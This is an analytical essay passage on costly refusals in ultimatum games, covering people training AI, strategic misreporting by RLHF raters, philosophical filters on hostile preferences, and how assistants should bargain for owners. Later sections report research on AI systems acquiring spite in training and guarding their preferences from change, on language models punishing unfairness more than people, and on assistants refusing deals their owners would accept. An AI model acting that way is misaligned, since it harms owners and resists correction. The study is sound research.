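A selfish person could have behaved this way. The experimenters paid a bonus of 5 per cent of the earnings from one randomly chosen round, and promised 15 per cent in the follow-up. Half of the offers were low, and these averaged 2 dollars. Refusing all the low offers therefore cost a participant 5 cents on average (0.5 × 2 dollars × 5 per cent). If the refusals taught the AI to offer 1 dollar more, the participant would earn an extra 15 cents from a follow-up round with it.

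The second experiment, with about 335 people, removed this incentive for some of them. One group expected to face the AI they trained, another learned that only other participants would face it, and a third heard nothing about training. Both training groups refused low offers more often than the third group, by about 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, so people refused more even when they didn't expect to face the AI themselves. The researchers found no difference between the two training groups, but with groups of this size they could have missed a true difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations, so self-interest may still have played some part.

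Those refusals look more like norm enforcement than ordinary threats, because the person refusing could not expect better offers from that AI. Treiman and colleagues mention that people may instead have trained a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes a further version in which participants learned that nobody in the study would face the AI, and the results were much the same. That counts against the hope of a returned favour, and it also makes it less likely that people refused mainly to help the next participant.

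The mention of training may have made people feel watched, which had increased refusals in the Hefei experiment. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that people in the training group still gave up money to make the AI fairer after the researchers removed the webcam icon. The icon is therefore unlikely to explain their choices, although participants still knew that someone would use those choices.

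### After the training ends

The 2023 work became part of a longer series. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants who had trained an AI in a session of about five minutes came back two or three days later to play again. The researchers told them their choices would no longer train anything, but they kept refusing as they had in the first session.

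Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. The first session may also have changed what people considered an acceptable offer, just as participants in the Teacher experiments came to share some of the Teacher's dislike of unequal splits. Or people may have wanted to be consistent. Asking the same people to judge an unfair split between two strangers would help distinguish a new standard from a habit of pressing "reject", since a new standard should affect that judgement and the habit shouldn't.

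The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that people may not have thought about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out" by rejecting whatever felt unfair.

Telling people that the training is over doesn't restore their earlier behaviour. To learn how they normally bargain, it is safer to observe their choices before mentioning training.

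### Training an AI to refuse

In the earlier experiments, the AI was learning to make offers, so refusing a low one could teach it to offer more. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants instead trained an AI to respond to offers. In a later session, the AI would respond to offers from the participants themselves or from other people.

Someone who cares only about money and expects to make proposals to this AI later should accept every offer. Accepting 2 dollars out of 10 earns 2 dollars now and trains the AI to accept 2 dollars later, when the participant will keep the other 8. Refusing gives up the 2 dollars and trains the AI to reject the participant's own low offers later.

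Participants in the three experiments rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation. The rejections are good evidence that money was not the participants' main concern. They are weaker evidence of how carefully participants thought, because someone who had decided after long reflection that an AI should turn down unfair offers would make the same choices.

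### What the experiments leave open

In the 2023 experiments, refusing an unfair offer cost at most 15 cents, and only if the computer picked that round for payment. With 24 rounds, refusing a nominal 3 dollars cost about 0.6 cents on average. Since people refuse less often when more money is at stake, we can't tell from these experiments whether they would give up a day's wages to teach an AI. All the studies also used the ultimatum game, where an equal split is an obvious standard of fairness, but people training an AI to allocate kidneys might disagree about whether fairness means favouring the youngest patients or those who have waited longest.

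The 2023 experiments also left participants to guess how the AI would learn. If it learned to maximise its own earnings, refusals would push it to offer more. If it learned to minimise the participant's earnings, it would make the offers they refused, because a refusal leaves them with nothing. Treiman and colleagues expect people to adapt to whichever goal they are told the AI has. A record of a refusal should therefore include what the person believed the system would do with the refusal.

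### How a lesson distorts the estimate

Suppose a responder would normally accept 3 dollars out of 10, but refuses it to teach an AI. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, refusing this offer implies an envy weight α above 0.75. If the responder's true α is 0.5, accepting is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 dollar, and refusing is worth nothing apart from its teaching value. If teaching the AI is worth 2 dollars to the responder, refusing is better by 1 dollar. A system that doesn't account for this teaching value will wrongly infer that α is above 0.75.

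More offers of the same size won't correct the error, because this responder refuses them as often as someone with an α of 1 and no wish to teach. Under the noisy-rational rule with a consistency of 1, both refuse 73 per cent of the time. For the second person, accepting is worth 3 − 4 = −1 dollar.

| | α = 0.5, lesson worth 2 dollars | α = 1, no wish to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 3 dollars while training an AI | 73% | 73% |
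| Refuses 3 dollars when nothing is learning | 27% | 73% |
| Lowest share worth accepting in ordinary life | 25% | 33% |

If an assistant estimated an α of 1 from the training rounds and then bargained for the first person, it would refuse offers between 25 and 33 per cent that this person would have accepted. The error could be even larger, because people training an AI in the second experiment of 2023 also refused more offers of 4 dollars. Those offers were 40 per cent of the total, and refusing them implies an α above 2.

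### What a lesson can still show

The same refusal may be good evidence of how the person wants an AI to behave. Someone who gives up 3 dollars so that strangers will get better offers apparently thinks an AI shouldn't offer people 30 per cent. That view matters more to a company building an AI that makes offers, while the smallest amount the person would accept matters more for an assistant that accepts offers on their behalf.

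In a similar example from Treiman, people who know they are training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual. She suggests that a car trained this way could be more dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights. The careful driving may still show how people want the car to drive, but the car needs to learn from ordinary driving to predict what the driver behind it will do.

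People already deliberately teach the systems that recommend music and videos. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gives the example of a listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song because they fear getting too many like it. This is a small costly refusal, since the listener gives up a song they enjoy. A system that infers the listener dislikes the song is mistaken, although the listener does want fewer recommendations like it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who choose what to follow and share partly to change other people's feeds and so resist the suppression of marginalised groups.

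People who deliberately train a system can teach it bad things. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. The users' behaviour was evidence of what they wanted Tay to write, but it gave Microsoft no reason to allow those messages.

### Offers made by machines

People may also refuse an offer because it comes from a machine, whether or not the machine is learning. Several older studies found that responders accepted unfair offers more often from computers than from people, while one found the reverse. In 2023, Treiman and colleagues found no difference. More recent experiments also conflict.

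Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games, including the ultimatum game. ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for the other player, who still received the money. On average, responders demanded at least 4.17 units from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a human. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations.

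*Lay Belief about AI and Its Decision-Making* (Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, 2026) found a difference in the other direction. Participants could accept 10 cents out of a dollar or leave both sides with nothing, and those who believed an AI had made the offer accepted it more often. According to PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*, participants in a related study had rated AI decisions at 8.35 on a nine-point scale from "feeling" to "reason", and a typical human's at 4.33. Vijayakumar and colleagues think people become more calculating when they expect the other side to be rational.

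Part of the disagreement may depend on who, if anyone, gets the AI's share. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, varied this in a laboratory game where players divided 100 points. Responders accepted unfair offers from a human and from an AI with no human beneficiary about equally often. When the AI's earnings might go to another participant, they accepted more of its unfair offers.

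Envy predicts the opposite, because responders should be more willing to refuse when someone else ends up ahead. The beneficiary had not made the offer, though, so responders may not have wanted to take money from someone who had done nothing wrong. Unlike in an ordinary ultimatum game, players also took turns making offers for up to three stages, and delay reduced what they could earn, so an early refusal could have been an attempt to get a better deal.

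Fu and colleagues also review studies that make refusals harder to interpret. In a repeated game, Borthakur and colleagues found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than the same offers from a human, but rejected advantageous ones less often. Erlei and colleagues found that many responders would rather face a human than an AI, even if that cost them money. Someone who pays to avoid an AI may object to dealing with a machine rather than to the offers it makes.

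People may also apply different rules to machines. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) had 2,658 people in Britain and the United States rate how appropriate various choices were. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so their ratings measured what they thought others believed. They rated rejecting an offer as more appropriate when it came from a language model acting for someone than when the same offer came from a human. They also rated rejection by a model as no less appropriate than rejection by a human, so people don't seem to mind an assistant that turns down bad offers for its owner.

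Given these results, someone who refuses a price from a chatbot might accept it from a shopkeeper, or the reverse. A system that interprets refusals therefore needs information about whether the person thought they were dealing with a machine and who they thought would get the money.

### Raters who misreport on purpose

Companies often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the system learns a reward that predicts their choices. When raters disagree, the system has to combine their preferences, so each rater has a reason to exaggerate their own.

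Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study when raters can gain by misreporting what they want the AI to do. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain this way, whatever the other raters do. The responder who refuses an offer of 30 per cent so that strangers get better offers may therefore be honest in this sense, even though the refusal misrepresents what they would accept themselves.

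They prove that two recent methods for learning from several raters are not strategyproof. One of them maximises the raters' average benefit. In this example, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about detail, and the system must choose between a balanced answer and a short one. The numbers come from their proof, but the story does not.

| | Balanced answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
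| Value to the rater who wants brevity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the rater who wants detail | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the first rater reports by pretending to dislike detail | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total the system then calculates | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the system chooses the balanced answer. If the first rater rejects detail that they don't actually mind, it chooses the short answer. The first rater then gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

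A single rater can do far more damage in the worst case. If one rater strongly disagrees with all the others and claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, this can steer the system to behaviour worth almost nothing to the group, even if much better behaviour was available. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the system only becomes more certain of the false report. These are proofs about what could happen, so they don't show how often raters behave this way.

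Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a fully strategyproof method with k raters can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter does badly if everyone else disagrees with that voter, and choosing between two fixed options does badly if both are poor.

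Their remedy is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates separately how much each rater cares about each feature, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result given the remaining uncertainty. Suppose three raters give detail weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the third claims a weight of 5, the average jumps from 0.4 to 1.87, but the median stays at 0.4. The first rater can't lower the median by exaggerating either, and reporting a weight above 0.4 would raise it.

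The median also ignores strong feelings that are sincere. If the true weights are 0, 0 and 0.9, the average is 0.3 but the median is zero, so the system disregards a feature that matters a great deal to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the remedy's loss in average benefit is at most roughly

c₁ × √(d/k) + c₂ × k × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of comparisons from each, and c₁ and c₂ are factors that don't depend on these numbers directly. The first part is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more raters take part. The second comes from errors in estimating what each rater wants. Doubling the number of raters doubles it unless each rater makes four times as many comparisons. The possible gain from misreporting also shrinks with more comparisons, but it never quite disappears.

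These guarantees assume that the system can adjust every feature independently. Brevity and detail can't be adjusted independently, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer. An assistant with only one owner avoids the conflict between raters, but its owner may still refuse an offer they find acceptable in order to influence what it learns.

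## Deciding how much weight the signal gets

When an owner refuses offers, an assistant has to work out what the owner values and then decide what to do about it. Knowing what the owner values doesn't always settle what to do. An assistant may be certain that its owner would enjoy seeing a rival go bankrupt and still have no reason to help make that happen. It may also have to answer an offer within a minute, before it knows why its owner refused the last one.

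### One offer under three readings

Suppose an assistant is selling something for its owner. The sale would create a gain of 100 dollars, and the buyer's price would leave 25 of them to the owner, who has turned down such splits before. The buyer will see the answer and can read a message, but will never deal with the owner again. The assistant can accept, accept and complain, or refuse. What each option is worth depends on the owner's motive (the numbers are invented):

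- If the owner dislikes inequality for its own sake, with an envy weight α of 0.8, accepting is worth 25 − 0.8 × 50 = −15 dollars. Refusing is worth 0. A complaint doesn't help, because the split stays unequal.
- If the owner refuses only to get better offers later, a refusal achieves nothing here. Accepting is worth 25 dollars and refusing 0.
- If the owner wants to uphold a rule, what matters is that the buyer gets the message. Say that sending it by refusing is worth 30 dollars to the owner and sending it in writing 20. Refusing is then worth 30, accepting silently 25, and accepting with a complaint 45.

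The table shows how many dollars the owner loses compared with the best option.

| What the owner wants | Accept | Accept and complain | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Better offers later | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| To uphold a rule | 20 | 0 | 15 |

The earlier example of updating beliefs about one owner ended with probabilities of 0.31 for levelling, 0.24 for a threat and 0.45 for norm enforcement. Given these probabilities, refusing loses 12.75 dollars on average, accepting silently loses 13.65, and accepting with a complaint loses only 4.65. If the assistant thinks a threat and norm enforcement are equally likely, it should refuse only when the probability of levelling is above 57 per cent.

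If the buyer will never learn why the sale fell through, neither a complaint nor a refusal can send the buyer a message. An owner who wants equality should still refuse, but the other two kinds of owner should take the 25 dollars. The assistant then needs to be about 63 per cent sure that the owner wants equality before it refuses.

Now suppose the buyer is a dealer who will make four more offers, and a refusal has an even chance of raising each from 25 to 40 dollars. Refusing brings in 4 × 0.5 × 15 = 30 dollars on average, more than the 25 it costs. It also satisfies the wish for equality and delivers the message. If a complaint alone wouldn't move the dealer, refusing is best under all three readings, so the assistant doesn't need to know which is right.

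In the one-off sale, a reliable answer from the owner would save 4.65 dollars on average, so asking is worthwhile if it costs the owner less than that. The assistant should ask about the choice rather than the motive, since the punishers in Zurich described their own wish for revenge poorly. For example, "Would you take this if the buyer never found out?" is easier to answer than "Why do you refuse?"

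### Mistakes, anger and malice

So far the assistant has served whatever the owner wants. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi gives two reasons not to do this. He was a utilitarian who judged actions by how well they satisfied everyone's preferences taken together, but he did not count every preference.

First, he separates manifest preferences from true ones and counts only the true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or emotions strong enough to hinder rational choice. True preferences are those the person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. An owner who refuses an offer because they wrongly expect to meet the buyer again therefore truly prefers to accept.

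The same probably goes for an owner who refuses in anger but would accept ten minutes later. That settles whether anger is part of what people want or an obstacle to it, but only by definition. Someone who thinks anger helps them recognise an insult would disagree about which state of mind is suitable.

Second, Harsanyi excludes some true preferences, including "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He bases our moral duties to others on goodwill and sympathy, and argues that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another out of ill will. He still counts people with such wishes as members of the moral community, but excludes the hostile part of their personality when defining the common good.

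This would exclude much of what α measures. But the same α can describe either resentment of someone else's success or a demand to be treated as an equal, and most people would exclude only the resentment. Harsanyi had no formal test for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, and wrote that a satisfactory theory of the difference would be a major step forward.

As with spite, a designer who decides to exclude envy should exclude it from the system's choice of actions but keep it in the model that predicts what people will do.

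### Counting hostile wishes or filtering them out

In *Laundering preferences* (2010, first published in 1986), Goodin describes the problem that such exclusions address. If we judge outcomes only by how well they satisfy people, we can't distinguish between the satisfaction of eating when starving and the satisfaction of being cruel. Goodin proposes "input filters", which remove certain kinds of preference before anyone adds up the rest.

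The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take the opposite view. Chang (2000) reports in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that they judge laws only by how they affect people's well-being, and that they count "tastes for fairness" like any other tastes. They expect sadistic wishes to do little harm in practice, because the victims' losses will usually outweigh the sadist's gain.

If a dollar matters equally to both sides, accepting the 25-dollar offer, for example, is worth −15 to the envious owner and 75 to the buyer, a total of 60, while refusing is worth 0 to both. The sale has the higher total even with the envy counted in full. Refusing would have the higher total only if the owner's α were above 2.

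The argument is less reassuring when many people share the wish. If a thousand onlookers would each get 10 cents' worth of pleasure from seeing the buyer lose 75 dollars, their pleasure adds up to 100 dollars and outweighs the loss. Chang points out that a large enough majority will outweigh a persecuted minority, however mild each person's hatred is. A company that adds up the preferences of millions of users has the same problem.

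Ronald Dworkin's filter is broader than Harsanyi's. He would count personal preferences, which concern what people get for themselves, and ignore external preferences, which concern what others get. He argues that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because a person's prospects then depend on how much others like them as well as on competing needs. H.L.A. Hart replied that leaving out external preferences could equally be called undercounting, since it ignores part of what some people care about. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what Dworkin has to prove.

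Dworkin's filter also removes preferences that come from kindness. An onlooker who pays to punish someone for robbing a stranger has an external preference, and in Yamagishi's data people who punished on behalf of others tended to treat others well. Harsanyi's narrower list of exclusions would keep the onlooker's preference unless it came from malice.

### Retribution as a judgement

Someone who wants a cheat to lose money may object to both sides of this dispute. They believe the cheat deserves it, and that belief, unlike a desire for coffee, can be right or wrong. Whether it is a reason to act depends on whether it is right, not on how many people share it.

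Chang reports several versions of this argument, which concern moral and political views in general rather than retribution. Dworkin says that a Nazi's political preferences compete with utilitarianism as a theory of what is right, so a utilitarian has to reject them as false instead of satisfying them. Brian Barry finds it eccentric for a utilitarian to treat another person's moral judgement as an ingredient in their own. Chang accepts that a utilitarian can count such views without logical contradiction, but he thinks that doing so turns the utilitarian into something like a pollster, who acts on what people believe about justice without asking whether it is true.

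An assistant can look for signs that its owner's wish to punish someone rests on a judgement about what that person deserves. Suppose the owner wants to leave a harsh review of a dealer, then learns that head office had set the price. An owner who thought the dealer deserved the review should drop the idea, while one who simply wants the dealer to lose will not. On average, people who imposed the hidden fines in Zurich behaved like the first owner, spending less when a computer had made the unfair choice. Such a judgement may still be wrong, but the assistant can discuss with the owner what the dealer did and whether the penalty is proportionate.

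Kaplow and Shavell also argue against giving fairness any weight beyond people's preferences, on the grounds that anyone who does so must sometimes favour an outcome that is worse for everybody. An assistant would do this if it refused 25 dollars on a principle its owner didn't share, because the owner would lose 25 dollars and the buyer 75. Chang answers that a theory of fairness can give priority to a rule against making everyone worse off. Fairness then matters only where people's interests conflict and someone affected wants to invoke it. An assistant following such a theory would never refuse in the name of fairness when everyone affected would rather it accepted.

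### What a good assistant would do

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for an AI system. People's preferences change, conflict and depend on context, and some are morally unacceptable. The paper proposes that a system should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Preferences would then be evidence about the standards and about how to help a particular person.

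They sketch standards for a general-purpose assistant. It doesn't assume that a preference shown in one context holds in another. It informs people's hard choices but leaves the decisions to them. It respects their values, which may matter more than an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse if asked to harm others directly.

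This approach makes the 25-dollar offer easier to judge. Any seller may decline a sale, and the buyer had no right to the 75 dollars. The assistant can therefore decline the offer for an envious owner without first deciding whether envy deserves weight in a social total. Posting false reviews to ruin the buyer would be different, because it takes away something the buyer already has. Costly refusals will often be acceptable, while costly punishments need more justification.

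The drawback is that the dispute over hostile wishes moves into the negotiation of the assistant's role, because some people will want assistants that help with revenge and others will want assistants that refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few norms is easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, and that people can use different systems where a system hardly affects outsiders. But a negotiating assistant always affects the other side, so it is one of the cases where agreement matters most.

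### How training could produce spite

The dispute has assumed that the hostility belongs to a person. In 2023 Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, considered how an AI system could acquire it. They use "spite" broadly, so that it covers retribution as well as ill will towards people who have done nothing wrong. They describe four routes:

- Spite can work as a commitment. If others give way to a system because it seems willing to bear heavy losses in a conflict, training may favour a system that really wants to hurt its opponents.
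- It can raise the score directly. If developers keep whichever system beats the others, harming the others helps.
- It can come from people. A system that imitates people who retaliate even when they gain nothing may learn to want retaliation.
- It can be a failure of generalisation, in which a limited habit of punishing spreads to situations where it makes no sense.

Training may also fail to correct excessive harshness. Suppose several systems learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. While they all cooperate, none of them carries out the punishment, so training never penalises its severity. The first betrayal might come only after the developers have released the systems.

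Macé and colleagues worry that a spiteful AI system might cause suffering because it values suffering. Such a system also has less reason to settle a dispute peacefully, since it counts the other side's losses as a gain. They expect AI systems to protect their preferences from change, so early training could have lasting effects. Reducing spite might then help even if developers otherwise fail to give a system the goals they intended. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this is possible, because nobody can yet predict how the motives a system picks up during training turn into its final goals.

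Their proposals include rewarding systems for absolute rather than relative performance, searching for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalising it there, telling human demonstrators how to behave towards others, and filtering out human feedback that could teach spite.

Filtering is difficult because a spiteful refusal can look like any other. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recorded refusals are spiteful and a filter classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It removes 45 spiteful refusals and 95 legitimate ones, so about two thirds of its deletions are mistakes. Those mistakes would teach the system that people object to less than they do. Macé and colleagues say that developers still need good tests for telling spite from justified punishment, and the experiments with hidden fines could serve as a model.

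### Would a system without spite be easy to exploit?

A buyer who knows that an assistant will accept anything can offer it 1 dollar out of 100. Macé and colleagues take seriously a version of this objection, that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI system they believe is less spiteful. If the system shares human values, people lose out too.

They give two replies. First, other parties may not change their behaviour, either because they know too little about what shaped the system's preferences to notice the difference or because they have committed themselves to a bargaining position regardless. Second, the measures are most likely to matter where developers have failed to give a system the right goals, and in that case a worse deal for the system isn't a loss for people. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

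The first reply is weak for a popular assistant, because if a million people use the same model, buyers can learn from earlier deals how it responds to a low offer. The second reply doesn't apply to an assistant that works as intended, which is the one its owner cares about.

An assistant can refuse an offer without spite. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour at times. An owner could tell an assistant to reject every offer below 40 per cent, and it could follow that rule without wanting the buyer to lose anything. Unlike a selfish person, software that can't reconsider its rule won't back down in a one-off deal, so its threat works as long as buyers know about the rule. If they don't, they will offer 30 per cent, and both sides will lose sales they would both have preferred to make.

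### How language models punish

In experiments, language models already tend to punish unfairness. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared four models with 1,017 people in a game of third-party punishment. They ran each model once per participant, giving it a description of that person. In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another, either equally or by keeping 16 to 20. An onlooker with 10 points could pay a fee of 0 to 9 points to take away everything the divider had kept.

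People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the fee rose. The models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped as soon as the split moved from 15/15 to 16/14, then stayed high. At the highest fee, punishing a 16/14 split means giving up nine tenths of one's own points because the split is one point away from equal. In a statistical analysis, the fee accounted for 31 per cent of the influence on people's decisions and between 11 and 28 per cent of the influence on the models' decisions. One older model, GPT-3.5, punished more when the fee was higher.

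Liu and colleagues also asked people and models for emotion ratings before and after each decision. In a second study without these questions, both groups punished less. The questions made a bigger difference for three of the four models than for people. An assistant might therefore respond more harshly to an offer if a developer has it first describe how it feels about the offer.

These results are weak evidence of what the models would do if they had something to lose. The people gave up at most 0.09 yuan in a round, little more than a US cent, and the models gave up nothing. But an assistant that bargains for its owner is in a similar position to the models, since the owner bears the loss. The two models trained to reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, took more account of the fee than the other two. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they may weigh costs more like people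 do.

An assistant with this tendency could refuse 25 dollars because of its own training, even if its owner would have accepted. The risk is greatest when the assistant has seen few of the owner's decisions. A developer can check for this by offering both of them the same unfair split at several stakes. If the owner accepts more often as the stakes rise and the assistant doesn't, the assistant isn't following the owner's preferences.

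### What people think an AI may refuse

In the second of their two experiments, Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 Americans to rate how appropriate it would be to reject each of 11 possible splits. They found that people don't seem to mind a model turning down offers for its owner.

The study could have missed a small objection. Participants rated a model's rejection of an offer of nothing about 0.1 points lower than a person's, on a scale from −1 to 1. That difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 splits. If people have reservations, they may concern the lowest offers, which an assistant is most likely to refuse.

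People were more critical of models that make the first move. In the other experiment, 1,153 British participants rated ways of dividing money in a dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. They rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both people and models, but they rated eight of the 11 splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when a model chose them.

The Americans were more approving of rejecting ultimatum offers from a model only when the model offered more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people dislike a model being too generous at its owner's expense. People may therefore object to an assistant's offers whether it asks for too much or too little.

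These ratings concern a single anonymous game and come from two Western countries. The participants judged only whether a model may reject an offer. They might answer differently if they knew that the model was refusing because its owner was envious, or because of a habit it picked up in training.
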